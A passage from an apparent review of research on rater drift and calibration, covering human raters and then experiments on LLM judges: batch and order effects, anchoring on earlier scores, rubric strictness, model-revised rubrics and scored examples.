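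These delays test whether raters forget their training, not whether they drift while rating. Someone who rates nothing for two weeks sees no run of poor essays that could shift a threshold and no unexpected fault that could suggest a new criterion. If the items being rated cause drift, the trials therefore leave out its cause.

Raters who start out more accurate also do not necessarily drift more slowly. Suppose untrained raters begin 0.5 points too severe, trained raters begin 0.2 points too severe, and both groups become 0.3 points more severe over 300 essays. The trained raters remain more accurate, finishing 0.5 points too severe rather than 0.8, but they have drifted just as far.

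### Working raters and long runs of scoring

Davis's study comes closer to testing a long run of scoring. Training increased the 20 teachers' agreement with one another and with the reference scores. They then scored 100 spoken answers in each of three sessions over about three weeks. Their scoring patterns changed little in the later sessions, but their agreement with the reference scores continued to rise somewhat, so they did not lose accuracy over the 300 answers.

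However, the teachers reviewed the rubric and listened to scored examples at the start of every session, which may have kept their standards steady. Every teacher had both the training and these reminders, so the study cannot show which of them helped. Successive scores were slightly but significantly correlated, which suggests that the teachers judged each answer partly in relation to the previous one. Davis found that the more proficient raters went back to the examples more often.

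Before training, when the teachers had seen scored examples but not the rubric, their severity and consistency were already typical of working language tests. Experienced teachers may therefore need less training than the students in most trials, so a trial with students can overstate how much training would help a board whose raters are already experienced.

Among working raters, the results are mixed. Raczynski randomly assigned 66 experienced essay raters to learn the standard either in a group or at their own pace, then had them all score the same 50 essays. The two methods were about equally effective. This suggests that group discussion may be unnecessary, but because both groups received frame-of-reference training, the experiment doesn't show whether the training itself works. Raczynski also describes a study by Weigle (1998) in which 16 essay raters became more consistent after training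 but still differed from one another in severity.

*Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a trial in which Weitz and colleagues (2014) recruited 21 physicians to score videos of 242 medical students performing physical examinations. Some of the physicians had first attended a 90-minute workshop, where they scored and discussed four videos. The workshop made them more severe but had no measurable effect on their accuracy, judged by how close their scores were to an expert panel's. With only 21 raters, the study might have missed a moderate improvement. Cesare and Dickinson also cite four reports from the 1980s in which frame-of-reference training did not reliably improve accuracy.

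Supervisors who observe trainee doctors often take their criteria from their own training and recent experience, so the criteria differ between supervisors. *Guidelines: The do's, don'ts and don't knows of direct observation* recommends teaching them common standards, but says that training can reduce these differences, not eliminate them. Annual appraisals also rely on memory. Pulakos noted in 1984 that her results were most relevant where people rate immediately, as in job interviews, and left open whether training would help with ratings made after six months or a year.

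To test drift directly, researchers could randomly assign raters to training or a control course and then have them score several hundred papers. They could include papers with known target scores at regular intervals, without identifying them, to measure whether trained raters' severity changes more slowly than the control group's. Halfway through, they could also make good papers rarer for some raters in each group, to see whether training keeps raters' criteria from shifting when the mix changes. Testing companies already hide check papers in ordinary scoring, so they could run such a trial without much new material.

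### Where the correct scores come from

The target scores behind these results can come from very few people. Gorman's came from three graduate students with experience assessing managers, who rated the videos separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed. The studies that Gorman and colleagues pooled used two of the same videos, with one set of agreed scores, so an unusual opinion on that panel could affect the results of several apparently separate studies.

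Agreement within a panel can also come partly from the procedure. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues asked three experts to rate an employee, then removed the less popular answers from the form and asked them to rate the employee again. The experts then discussed the remaining answers until they agreed. The resulting single score does not show how far apart the experts were at first. Raczynski kept the experts' separate scores for each essay as well as the agreed ones, to check whether raters were less accurate where the experts had disagreed.

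Using the same experts to teach and to test is circular. Suppose a panel wrongly regards interrupting an employee as a sign of decisiveness. If the trainer teaches this, the trainees will give higher scores to managers who interrupt, their scores will move closer to the panel's, and their measured accuracy will rise. The trial therefore measures how well the course passed on the panel's standard, whether or not that standard was good. An outside measure, such as how well a manager's team performed in the following year, could provide a partial check.

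This is often acceptable for an examination board. A board has the authority to decide what a 4 means, and students benefit if all its raters apply that decision. But sometimes nobody has decided on a rule yet, as when EvalGen users disagreed about extracting "Nike" from "#Nike". A trainer could teach graders either rule, and they would probably agree with one another afterwards, but the training would give no reason to prefer either.

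Frame-of-reference training can discourage trainees from finding a missing criterion. Examiners who disagree at a range-finding meeting may reword the rubric, but in a frame-of-reference session the experts have already settled the score, and the trainer explains why it is right. A trainee who marks a manager down for making a promise he can't keep may have noticed something the panel missed, but the trainer will treat the lower score as an error.

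A team without a standard would therefore have to agree on some scores first, as examiners do in range-finding, and then train its graders. If the team later changes the standard because of a new case, it will have to revise the practice items and retrain the graders.

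## Experiments on whether an LLM judge's standard moves with the items it sees

A teacher marking her fortieth essay has already read 39 others, but an LLM judge can score each item without having seen the rest. If a developer calls the model separately for each item, the prompt contains only the instructions, the rubric and that item. The model itself does not change while it scores, so it retains nothing from earlier items and does not get tired.

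Many developers, however, have the model score a batch of items in one prompt so that they pay for the instructions only once. When the model writes the twelfth verdict in a batch of 25, it has already processed the other 24 items and its own first 11 verdicts. Any of these could influence that verdict, much as earlier lectures influenced people's ratings of an average lecture.

### Relevant passages before middling ones

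*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test that resembles the lecture experiments. For each of ten search queries, such as one about the life cycle of fleas, the researchers took passages that human assessors had scored 2 for relevance on a scale from 0 to 3. They put the same passages into two batches, after highly relevant passages (scored 3) in one and after irrelevant passages (scored 0) in the other. They ran 20 trials per query with each of four models. The table gives the models' average score for the passages that human assessors had scored 2.

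| Model | 4 passages after 4 relevant ones | 4 passages after 4 irrelevant ones | 8 passages after 8 relevant ones | 8 passages after 8 irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| LLaMa2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

Most of these differences are contrast effects, and Chen and colleagues note that human relevance assessors show the same tendency, known as threshold priming. The exception is LLaMa2-70B, whose contrast effect disappeared in longer batches and, in the longest, became a small, barely significant difference in the opposite direction.

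The experiment has the same weakness that Kravitz and Balzer found in the lecture studies, which is that it compares two groups without a baseline. Scoring each passage alone would have provided one. All four models are also old by now.

### The same proposals in 200 orders

In *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, Li and Ding (2026) gave three LLM judges the same 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Each prompt contained all 30 proposals, and the judge accepted or rejected them in turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the three judges, accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came just after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came just after an acceptance, a gap of 6.4 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 8.9).

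Part of the gap would appear even if the judge ignored its earlier verdicts. Suppose a judge always accepts the same 20 of 30 proposals. After an acceptance, it would accept 19 of the remaining 29 (66%), and after a rejection it would accept 20 of them (69%), a gap of 3.4 points.

Li and Ding allow for this with a statistical model that estimates the quality of each proposal separately. Its simplest version is:

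ln[P / (1 − P)] = θ + βY + γ + u

P is the probability of acceptance, and θ is the proposal's quality. Y is 1 if the judge accepted the previous proposal and 0 if not. γ applies only to the first proposal in a prompt, and u is the judge's leniency in that batch. The estimate of β, the coefficient on Y, was negative for Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so accepting one proposal made each judge less likely to accept the next. Claude's verdicts depended on its previous three verdicts, and the coefficient for the most recent one was about −1.06. If Claude had just accepted a proposal, the next one's chance of acceptance would fall from 50% to about 26%.

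Leniency also varied between batches, most for GPT-5.4-mini. When that judge was one standard deviation stricter than average, a proposal with a 50% chance in an average batch would have only a 25% chance. Every batch contained the same 30 proposals, so differences in the mix of proposals cannot explain this. The cause may be the order of the proposals or randomness in how the model generates its answers.

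Developers often shuffle the items several times and average the verdicts. Li and Ding show that this finds the best item if it is clearly ahead, but can mislead when comparing two groups. Suppose every proposal in one group has a quality θ of −0.5, which gives each a 38% chance of acceptance. In the other group, half have a θ of 0.77 and half −1.77, so their chances are 68% and 15%. Both groups have the same average quality, but the second group's acceptance rate is about 42%.

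This error comes from averaging percentages, so more shuffling does not remove it. In simulations with two groups of equal average quality, the usual test wrongly found a difference 18% of the time with 30 batches and 55% with 150. A test based on the statistical model did so about 5% of the time.

### What in a batch changes a verdict

Moving an item to a new batch changes its neighbours, their order and usually the item's own position in the list. Xie and Alanwar (2026) separated these influences in *Judged in Company*. In their main experiment, five fairly small models (4 to 9 billion parameters) each graded 2,000 social media comments for harm, 2,000 short student answers and 2,000 starred reviews. Each model graded the items first one at a time and then in batches of 25, with the batches drawn at random three times.

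When models judged harm or graded student answers, moving an item to another random batch changed 11 to 22% of decisions. Trivial changes, such as rewording the instructions, altered 4 to 8%. One student wrote, correctly, that an organism's optimum condition lies within its range of tolerance. One model marked this answer correct when graded alone and in one batch, but only partly correct in two other batches. Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, still changed 6 to 15% of their decisions. Only 3 to 4% of decisions changed on an easier question, whether a review deserved at least four stars.

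These changes hardly affected average accuracy. If two batches each produce wrong decisions on 30% of the items, but on different items, up to 60% of the decisions can differ. A developer who checks only accuracy on a labelled sample would probably approve the batches.

Xie and Alanwar isolated the influence of an item's neighbours by comparing new random batches with reshuffled versions of the old ones, which contain the same items. They used similar comparisons for the item's slot and for the order of the other items. That order accounted for 42 to 69% of the variation in the underlying scores between batches, and the slot for 9 to 32%. In a more precise follow-up, the choice of neighbours accounted for 11 to 22%. Random batches of 25 tend to have a similar mix of good and bad items, so this last figure may understate the effect of an unusually good or poor batch.

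Xie and Alanwar also edited the models' answers partway through. Replacing a model's earlier verdicts with verdicts from another batch while keeping the texts changed 7 to 23% of its decisions on the next item. Replacing the texts and keeping the verdicts changed 9 to 26%. A judge's standard within a batch therefore depends on both the other items and how it has already scored them.

### What voting leaves behind

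A developer can grade the same batch in several orders and take the majority verdict for each item. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, 52 to 60% of the changes between batches remained after voting over nine orders. Every order contains the same items, so voting cannot remove the influence of those items on the verdicts.

As a batch's influence on scores shrinks, the share of pass/fail decisions it changes falls more slowly. In Xie and Alanwar's statistical model, when half of all items pass and the batch accounts for 10% of the variation in underlying scores, about 14% of decisions change from one batch to another. When the batch accounts for 1% of the variation, 4.5% of decisions still change.

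Taking a majority vote over 15 batches with different neighbours did not restore the verdicts that the models gave when they graded each item alone. The majority still differed from those verdicts on 12.6% of decisions on average, compared with 16.0% for a single batch. Batching therefore shifts verdicts systematically, as well as making them vary from batch to batch. Gemma-4, for example, flagged 49% of the comments as harmful when it graded them alone, but only 31% in batches.

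A judge's verdict can still be wrong when it scores an item alone. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, when that verdict differed from the majority verdict from the 15 batches, the majority agreed with the human label more than half the time. Scoring items separately keeps the other items from affecting the verdict, but its accuracy still depends on the model and the rubric.

### When relevant items are rare

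In the dot experiments, people widened a category when its members became rare. *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews* (Hida, Ribeiro and Hida, 2026) provides some evidence on whether LLM judges do the same. Two models decided which studies to include in five literature reviews on software engineering, judging them either one at a time or in random batches of 20. The table shows how much batching changed the share of studies each model included.

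| Share of studies that were relevant | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9% | +7.8 points | −0.7 points |
| 3.5% | +4.3 points | +0.6 points |
| 10.5% | +3.5 points | −0.3 points |
| 17.4% | +10.5 points | +6.0 points |
| 53.0% | −25.3 points | −11.0 points |

When screening in batches, Llama included more studies if relevant ones were scarce and far fewer if they were common. When 2.9% of studies are relevant, more than half of random batches of 20 contain none, so Llama may have been including the best of a poor selection. This would match the shift seen in human raters. Hida and colleagues likewise suggest that the model moves towards including a middling share of each batch, but say that their design cannot identify the cause.

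The reviews also differed in topic and inclusion rules, and only one had many relevant studies. GPT-5-mini's results did not consistently fit the pattern. A better test would put the same borderline studies in batches with many relevant studies and in batches with few.

Telling the models the true share of relevant studies had little effect, and in batches it changed none of Llama's 6,642 decisions. A warning did not stop the shift in the dot experiments either.

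Albrecht and Spektor tested a neural network for prevalence-induced concept change, the term they use for the human shift. The network leaned towards the common category instead. They call it a "standard AI model", but it was a long short-term memory network, an older design for processing sequences, and not an LLM. It had a single hidden unit, took in five numbers at a time and classified the last.

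The lean appeared whether the categories in the training numbers were balanced, one category was rare, or the training switched between the two once or several times. But the network had learned from correct labels, which an LLM judge doesn't get while it scores a batch, so the result is a poor guide to how such a judge will behave. Albrecht and Spektor accept that more complex systems might behave differently, and Llama's results in the literature reviews suggest that some do.

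### Earlier scores in the prompt

Putting each item in its own prompt does not isolate it if the prompt also contains an earlier score. This can happen when a system sends a rejected draft back for revision and keeps the old score. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, in 192,000 calls. Some prompts also described the text as a revision and gave an attempt number and a prior score. The researchers chose the prior score at random from values below the pass mark of 4.

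Seven of the eight models scored the same texts lower when the prompt included this record. The average drop ranged from 0.03 points for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.71 for Claude-4.5-Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no reliable change.

This looks like assimilation to the earlier score, but the judge may also be reacting to the earlier failure that a low prior score implies. When GPT-4.1 scored a piece of creative writing, its score dropped by about the same amount whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9, which suggests that it was responding to the failure rather than to the number. But when it scored a summary, each extra point on the prior score raised its new score by about 0.27. Kapetanovic and colleagues could not separate the two influences because they did not test prior scores above the pass mark or irrelevant numbers.

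Wrong labels had a similar effect. When GPT-4.1 checked 219 commercial messages against compliance rules, showing it a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%. When the prompt also said to disregard such information, accuracy was 74% with or without the label. But the warning did not help with the summary, where the drop was 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63. Leaving old scores out of the prompt is more dependable than telling the judge to ignore them.

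### Several criteria in one prompt

A judge that scores one item at a time can apply all its criteria in one call or use a separate call for each criterion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. Two judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against rubrics, and the researchers measured the judges' accuracy against the majority verdict of three stronger models.

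Judging all the criteria together lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, became more likely to mark a criterion as met, especially if it was in the first or middle part of the list. The larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, changed much less.

The order of the criteria can also affect ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed their ten questions about hate speech, so that the question about genocide came first and the one about sentiment last. Most of the nine models became less likely to choose the more hateful answer, but the change was significant only in the four least capable, where the odds of that answer fell by a factor of 1.31 to 1.84. One possible reason is that an insult may seem mild after a question about genocide.

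Asking each question in a separate prompt left most models' severity about the same, but MiniMax M2.5's fell by 0.63 logits. A developer who switches formats partway through a project should therefore check whether the judge's severity has changed.

### Comparison with human raters

The table compares effects on people with effects on LLM judges. Separate scoring here means one item per prompt.

| Influence on the rater | People | LLM judges | Does separate scoring remove it? |
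|---|---|---|---|
| Much better or worse items just before | Often contrast, sometimes assimilation | Mostly contrast | Yes |
| Accepting the previous item | Evidence points both ways | Next acceptance less likely in three judges | Yes |
| Few items in the target category | Category widens if there is no feedback | Category seems to widen in one LLM, with no consistent pattern in another | Yes |
| A low earlier score for the same item | Estimates tend to move towards a number already shown | Lower scores in seven of eight models | Only if the prompt leaves the score out |

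Hampton found that people tend to repeat their last answer, but Xie and Alanwar cite research in which asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires avoided streaks of the same decision. Li and Ding's LLM judges also tended to avoid streaks.

Effects in the same direction can have different causes. Range-frequency theory predicts that a middling passage gets a higher score after irrelevant ones, but an LLM might also give the higher score because it has learned from human writing that verdicts in a list usually vary. The experiments on LLM judges mostly record the scores, which are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

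Scoring each item separately works whatever causes the drift, because it removes the other items from the prompt. Some instability remains. In Xie and Alanwar's tests of Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, renaming the label in front of an item changed about 2% of the decisions on items graded alone.

### What separate scoring costs

Repeating the instructions for every item is expensive, but many services offer a discount if consecutive prompts begin with the same text, because they can store the processed text in a cache. Xie and Alanwar give the cost per item, in input tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge):

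- one item per prompt, with a cache: cS + L
- a batch of k items, without a cache: S/k + L
- a batch of k items, with a cache: cS/k + L

S is the length of the shared instructions, L is the length of one item, and c is the price of cached text as a fraction of the normal price.

Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens, each item takes 200, a batch holds 25 items, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. With caching, scoring an item separately costs as much as 400 tokens at the normal price, and scoring it in a batch costs as much as 208. Without caching, the figures are 2,200 and 280. Voting over nine orders of a cached batch would cost 1,872 per item, more than four times as much as cached separate scoring, and much of the instability would remain.

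These figures exclude the cost of the judge's answers and of initially caching the instructions. The shared instructions must also come before the item, and some commercial services cache them only above a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens. On a developer's own server, cached text costs almost nothing, so scoring items separately costs about the same as scoring them in a cached batch.

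Batches are still useful when the purpose is to compare items, such as choosing the best three of 30 proposals. They may also be good enough for easy decisions like the one about star ratings. Xie and Alanwar recommend that anyone who uses batches report how many decisions differ from those made by scoring items separately, and how many differ between two random batches. Neither measurement requires human labels.

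Even if the judge starts afresh for every output, the developer whose criteria it is supposed to apply will remember the outputs she has already graded. If she grades 20 outputs to set up the judge, a run of poor ones may make her lenient, or the fifteenth may reveal a criterion she hadn't thought of. The judge will then apply whatever she wrote down to thousands of outputs, and its consistency may make an incomplete rubric look reliable.

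Using an LLM judge does make a late change in criteria easier to handle. Unlike a teacher, who has to recheck earlier essays herself, a developer can add the new criterion to the rubric and have the judge rescore every output with prompts that omit the old scores.

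## Trials of rubrics, scored examples and recalibration on LLM judges

Scoring each output in a separate prompt keeps the other outputs from shifting an LLM judge's standard, but that standard may still be the wrong one. A developer wants the judge to apply one standard consistently and wants that standard to match its users' standard. A remedy can achieve either aim without the other.

Kocielnik, Knudsen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Instance LLM Framework for Rating the Quality of Surgical Feedback*, measured both. GPT-4o rated surgeons' comments to trainees during operations, using behaviourally anchored scales like those in performance appraisal. Two people practised on 30 comments and then rated another 30 on the same scales. The table gives weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level.

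| Quality of the comment | Two runs of GPT-4o | GPT-4o and the people | The two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Urgency | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Actionability | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Timeliness | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Clarity | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Reflection | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

GPT-4o almost always repeated its own ratings, partly because the researchers used the setting that makes its answers most repeatable. It agreed with the human raters about as well as they agreed with each other, which is a good result but well below its agreement with itself. The study had no version without anchors, so we can't tell whether the anchors contributed to either result.

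### Strictness and the content of the rubric

Many rubrics for LLM judges are checklists of yes/no questions, and an output passes only if every answer is yes. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, tested how much a judge's strictness depends on the questions and how much on the model that answers them. They invented 12 cloud-computing accounts, planted two security weaknesses in each, and prepared 72 reports on the accounts. Of these, 24 were correct and 48 had a single flaw, such as a missed weakness or an invented one.

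A researcher's six checks passed 96% of the correct reports, while twelve checks written by the model Claude Opus 5.5 passed 4%. Both sets caught every flawed report. Rewriting the checks as a paragraph, having the judge score each one from 1 to 5, or switching the judge to another Claude model changed these figures by only a few points.

The judge with Opus's checks had a very low pass rate because the checks included extra criteria, not because its thresholds were strict. Nearly every check that failed a correct report required something outside the task, such as advice to disable anonymous access.

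Small errors in separate checks also add up. If ten checks each wrongly fail 5% of correct outputs, independently of one another, only about 60% (0.95¹⁰) of correct outputs will pass all ten. When the researchers allowed one "no" per report, another of Opus's rubrics passed 69% of correct reports instead of 6%.

The choice of judge mattered much more when the rubric left the judge to set a threshold. On a generic five-point scale where only a 5 counted as a pass, Claude Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56% and Opus 79%.

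Asgari and colleagues found a similar effect of content, using 160 answers and summaries that people had already marked as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. Without a rubric, the judge passed 81% of the faithful ones and caught 88% of the unfaithful ones. Ten generic checks lowered the first figure to 41% and raised the second only to 95%. About half of the faithful answers failed a check that forbade conclusions beyond what the source directly supports, because answering often meant combining several passages. When the judge read the same ten checks as one paragraph, it passed 75% of the faithful answers and summaries. This resembles Sadler's objection to adding up separate criteria, since a minor fault that would hardly affect an overall judgment is enough to fail an answer on a checklist.

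Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, also found that plain rubrics worked better. They compared five ways of prompting LLM judges on expert-graded essays, biology answers and responses to harmful requests. A single rubric in one prompt reduced the judges' error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. Breaking the rubric into smaller criteria did consistently worse than simpler methods. Refining the prompt automatically also did poorly, often because the prompt fitted the artificial examples generated for tuning too closely.

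A developer can fail to notice that a rubric is too strict if most of the outputs she tests it on are flawed. A rubric that passes 6% of correct outputs and catches 99% of flawed ones is about 89% accurate when nine-tenths of the outputs are flawed, but only 52% accurate when half are. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the rates for correct and flawed outputs separately.

### Rubrics that a model revises

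Asgari and colleagues had three Claude models review a researcher's rubric for gaps and ambiguities and revise it over four rounds, without any human grades. Under the original rubric, 97% of correct reports passed. After Opus's revisions, 6% passed in one run and 11% in another, mainly because Opus had added requirements that reports include advice on fixing the weaknesses. The pass rate was 6% after Haiku's revisions and 64% after Sonnet's.

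Human grades had the opposite effect. The researchers gave Opus 36 reports labeled pass or fail, and showed it where the judge, using Opus's own rubric, had disagreed with the labels. After Opus revised the rubric once, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 6% to just over 80%, and the judge still caught every flawed report it had caught before. In that revision, Opus made the advice optional and added an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the account.

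Further reviews without grades then removed much of what the rubrics had gained from the labels. Opus deleted the open question from nearly every rubric, in one case calling it "the vague completeness check". Sonnet replaced it with a closed list of the weaknesses it expected. The revised rubrics missed most unlisted omissions, which a human marker would need an emergent criterion to catch.

Having the model test its own rubric did not expose the problem. In one trial, the model wrote 72 test reports and the verdict each should get, and the judge matched 71 or 72 of those verdicts in every round. The rubric was still failing 94% of the real correct reports. The test missed this because the model's "good" reports included the same unnecessary advice that the rubric demanded.

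To control revisions, Asgari and colleagues measure what each check contributes. A check earns credit when it fails a flawed output and blame when it fails a correct one. If several checks fail the same output, they share the credit or blame equally:

share for each failing check = 1 / (number of checks that fail the output)

A check has a "unique catch" if it is the only one that fails a particular flawed report, so deleting it would let that report pass. If exactly two checks fail a flawed report, each gets half the credit, and deleting either one would still leave the report failing. The models deleted 186 checks in total during their reviews. Of these, 78 had a unique catch and only 2 had ever failed a correct report.

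The most effective safeguard rejected any change that would lose a catch no other check made or would fail one more correct report. It also froze every check that came from a person or from labelled reports. The table shows one series of Opus revisions for each starting rubric, with Sonnet as the judge. "Unforeseen omissions" are reports that omit a real weakness the rubric's author did not know about.

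| Rubric | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught | Unforeseen omissions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's rubric | 97% | 83% | 0% |
| After four reviews | 6% | 99% | 92% |
| After four reviews with the safeguard | 94% | 83% | 0% |
| Rubric revised from labelled reports | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| After four reviews | 81% | 85% | 8% |
| After four reviews with the safeguard | 81% | 100% | 100% |

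The safeguard preserves a rubric's gaps as well as its strengths, so the researcher's rubric still caught none of the unforeseen omissions. It also depends on the existing labels being right. A developer who changed her mind while grading, as EvalGen's users did, would have to relabel some outputs before her revision could pass.

Restricting a model to deleting or merging checks was safer than letting it write new ones. With this restriction, every measure on the security reports stayed at or above its starting value. On a set of summaries, the share of consistent summaries that passed fell from 78% to 71%, although a drop of that size could be due to chance.

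Developers use rubric scores as rewards in training. Asgari and colleagues also warn that if a model revises the rubric used to train another model of the same family, the rubric can absorb that family's habits. Training would then reward outputs for resembling what the family already produces, whether or not users want it. The researchers infer this from the revisions and did not train a model on the altered rubrics. All the revisers and judges were Claude models, so the study also can't show whether a reviser from another company would do better.

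### Agreement among judges and agreement with people

Developers who use several judges may take disagreement among them as a sign that the rubric is unclear. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested whether clarifying the disputed clauses helps. Five models from three companies scored practice items, and the researchers identified the rubric clauses they disagreed on most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote each of these clauses once, using the judges' reasons but no human scores. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other clauses in the same way.

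The table shows the results on new items. Agreement among the judges is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement with people uses a different measure for each kind of item, so those figures are comparable only within a row.

| Items | Among judges: original | Disputed clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten | With people: original | Disputed clauses rewritten | Other clauses rewritten |
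|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.577 | 0.646 | 0.572 | 0.501 | 0.494 | 0.516 |
| Medical conversations | 0.375 | 0.362 | 0.359 | 0.681 | 0.659 | 0.665 |
| Dialogue | 0.659 | 0.685 | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.735 | 0.748 |

For news summaries, rewriting the disputed clauses made the judges agree more with one another but did not make them agree more with people. For the other items, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. They caution that this does not prove that nothing changed. The test was also weak for the medical conversations, because the rewritten clauses applied to only 15% of those items.

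Rewriting a rubric without human scores can settle an ambiguity the wrong way. For example, if judges disagreed about "Nike" and "#Nike" as EvalGen's users did, an editor could make them agree on the rule the developer didn't want. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

Judges can also agree with one another because they miss the same problems. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Ratings of whether the language was acceptable had an average correlation of 0.36 between two judges, the same as between two people, but only 0.21 between a judge and a person. Ratings of whether an answer met the task's verifiable requirements correlated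 at 0.42 between a judge and a person, close to the 0.47 between two people.

Adding judges to a panel may therefore not fix a mismatch with users. Mukherjee and colleagues found that combined scores moved towards what the judges had in common, not towards the human ratings. A panel can make scores steadier because the judges' individual quirks partly cancel out, but it keeps any preference they share.

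### Definitions and what models learned in training

A definition in the prompt does not fully replace the concept a model learned in training. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine models decide whether online messages belonged to a category such as toxic or hateful. The models first got only the category's name, then prompts with more help, such as the official definition, four labelled examples, or both.

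Better prompts corrected only 34.8% of the original errors, and 20.8% of those in which the model had reported more than 90% confidence. The official definition raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%, and none of the other helpful prompts did better on average. Since accuracy barely rose even though about a third of the errors were corrected, the extra text must also have turned many correct answers into wrong ones.

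The researchers also asked each model to explain the category in its own words. Models whose explanations were closer to the official definition tended to be more accurate, so choosing a suitable model may work better than correcting an unsuitable one with a longer prompt. However, most of the models were from 2024. The study also counted every disagreement with the human labels as an error, though some of those labels may not follow the official definition.

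Definitions affected models more than people in an experiment by Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*. In it, 354 people rated news articles from 1 to 6 for four kinds of bias, each using one of three definitions for each kind. For example, "linguistic bias" meant slanted word choice for some people, grammar that obscures who did something for others, and demeaning labels for the rest. Four models rated all 300 articles under every definition.

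Changing the concept of linguistic bias moved people's average rating by up to 0.84 points and the models' by 1.08 to 1.47. For bias in how articles present context, the figures were 0.21 for people and 0.71 to 0.78 for models. The only case in which a model's ratings moved less than people's was Llama 3.1 8B on gender bias. Explaining the same concept at greater length usually made little difference. Wessel and colleagues suggest that people supplement any definition with their general idea of bias, whereas models apply the wording more literally.

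These findings are compatible, because a definition can change a judge's ratings a lot without making them correct. Casanova and colleagues also tried definitions borrowed from other datasets. Narrow definitions lowered the share of messages that models flagged and broad ones raised it, but the models' reported confidence hardly changed. A developer therefore can't use a judge's reported confidence to tell whether the rubric's definition differs from her own.

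### Scored examples in the prompt

For an LLM judge, the closest equivalent to frame-of-reference training is a scored example in the prompt. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested scored examples on 1,753 questions that each had four candidate answers. GPT-5.4 scored every answer from 1 to 10, and a question counted as correct if the best answer scored higher than the other three.

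Without an example, the model got 71.7% of the questions right. An example of a good answer to another question of the same type raised this to 72.4%, and an example of a poor answer raised it to 73.8%. Showing one of each also raised it by a point or two. A good answer from a different category, such as safety instead of mathematics, also gave 72.4%. The examples therefore seem to have helped more by making the model's general use of the scale steadier than by conveying what matters in a particular category. Each figure has a margin of error of about two points, so even this small effect is uncertain.

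The benefit disappeared when the researchers averaged eight scores for each answer. Accuracy was 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a poor one. Adding one sentence about what mattered in the category, such as the validity of the mathematical reasoning, helped more, raising accuracy from 71.7% to 74.7% with one score per answer and from 81.5% to 83.6% with eight.

Showing the model a scored example only partly resembles frame-of-reference training. The example's score came from GPT-5.4 itself, not an outside standard, and the prompt gave no reasons for it. The model also did not score the example first and then receive feedback on its error. That kind of feedback improved accuracy in some trials with people. A closer test would use several borderline items with experts' scores and explanations.

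Like Borman's measure for human raters, Lail and Markham's can't detect a general change in severity, because the best answer still gets the highest score if the model scores all four answers lower. So the trial doesn't show whether scored examples could correct a judge that is too severe.

Human-scored examples can add information about the users' standard, but the gains have also been modest. Casanova and colleagues raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 81.5% by providing four labelled examples. Mukherjee and colleagues tested three open models on health advice in three Indian languages and found that examples raised the models' correlation with human ratings from 0.08 to 0.12. One model that they had also trained on human ratings reached 0.18 with human-rated examples in its prompt. Han and Kim cite more encouraging work by Huynh and colleagues, in which representative examples tended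 to improve agreement between LLM judges and people.

The labelled reports in Asgari and colleagues' study come closer to frame-of-reference training. Opus received its rubric's results on practice items and the correct verdicts, but had to infer the reasons. It then wrote its conclusions into the rubric, where a person could read and correct them. The improvement was also much larger, but the original rubric was so bad that it had more room to improve.

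### Twelve judges and the same essays

Recalibration leaves the judge and its prompt unchanged and corrects the scores afterwards. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, shows how much correction the scores may need. He had 12 models from four providers score 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school examination. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 essays in English. Each model scored each of its essays at least three times.

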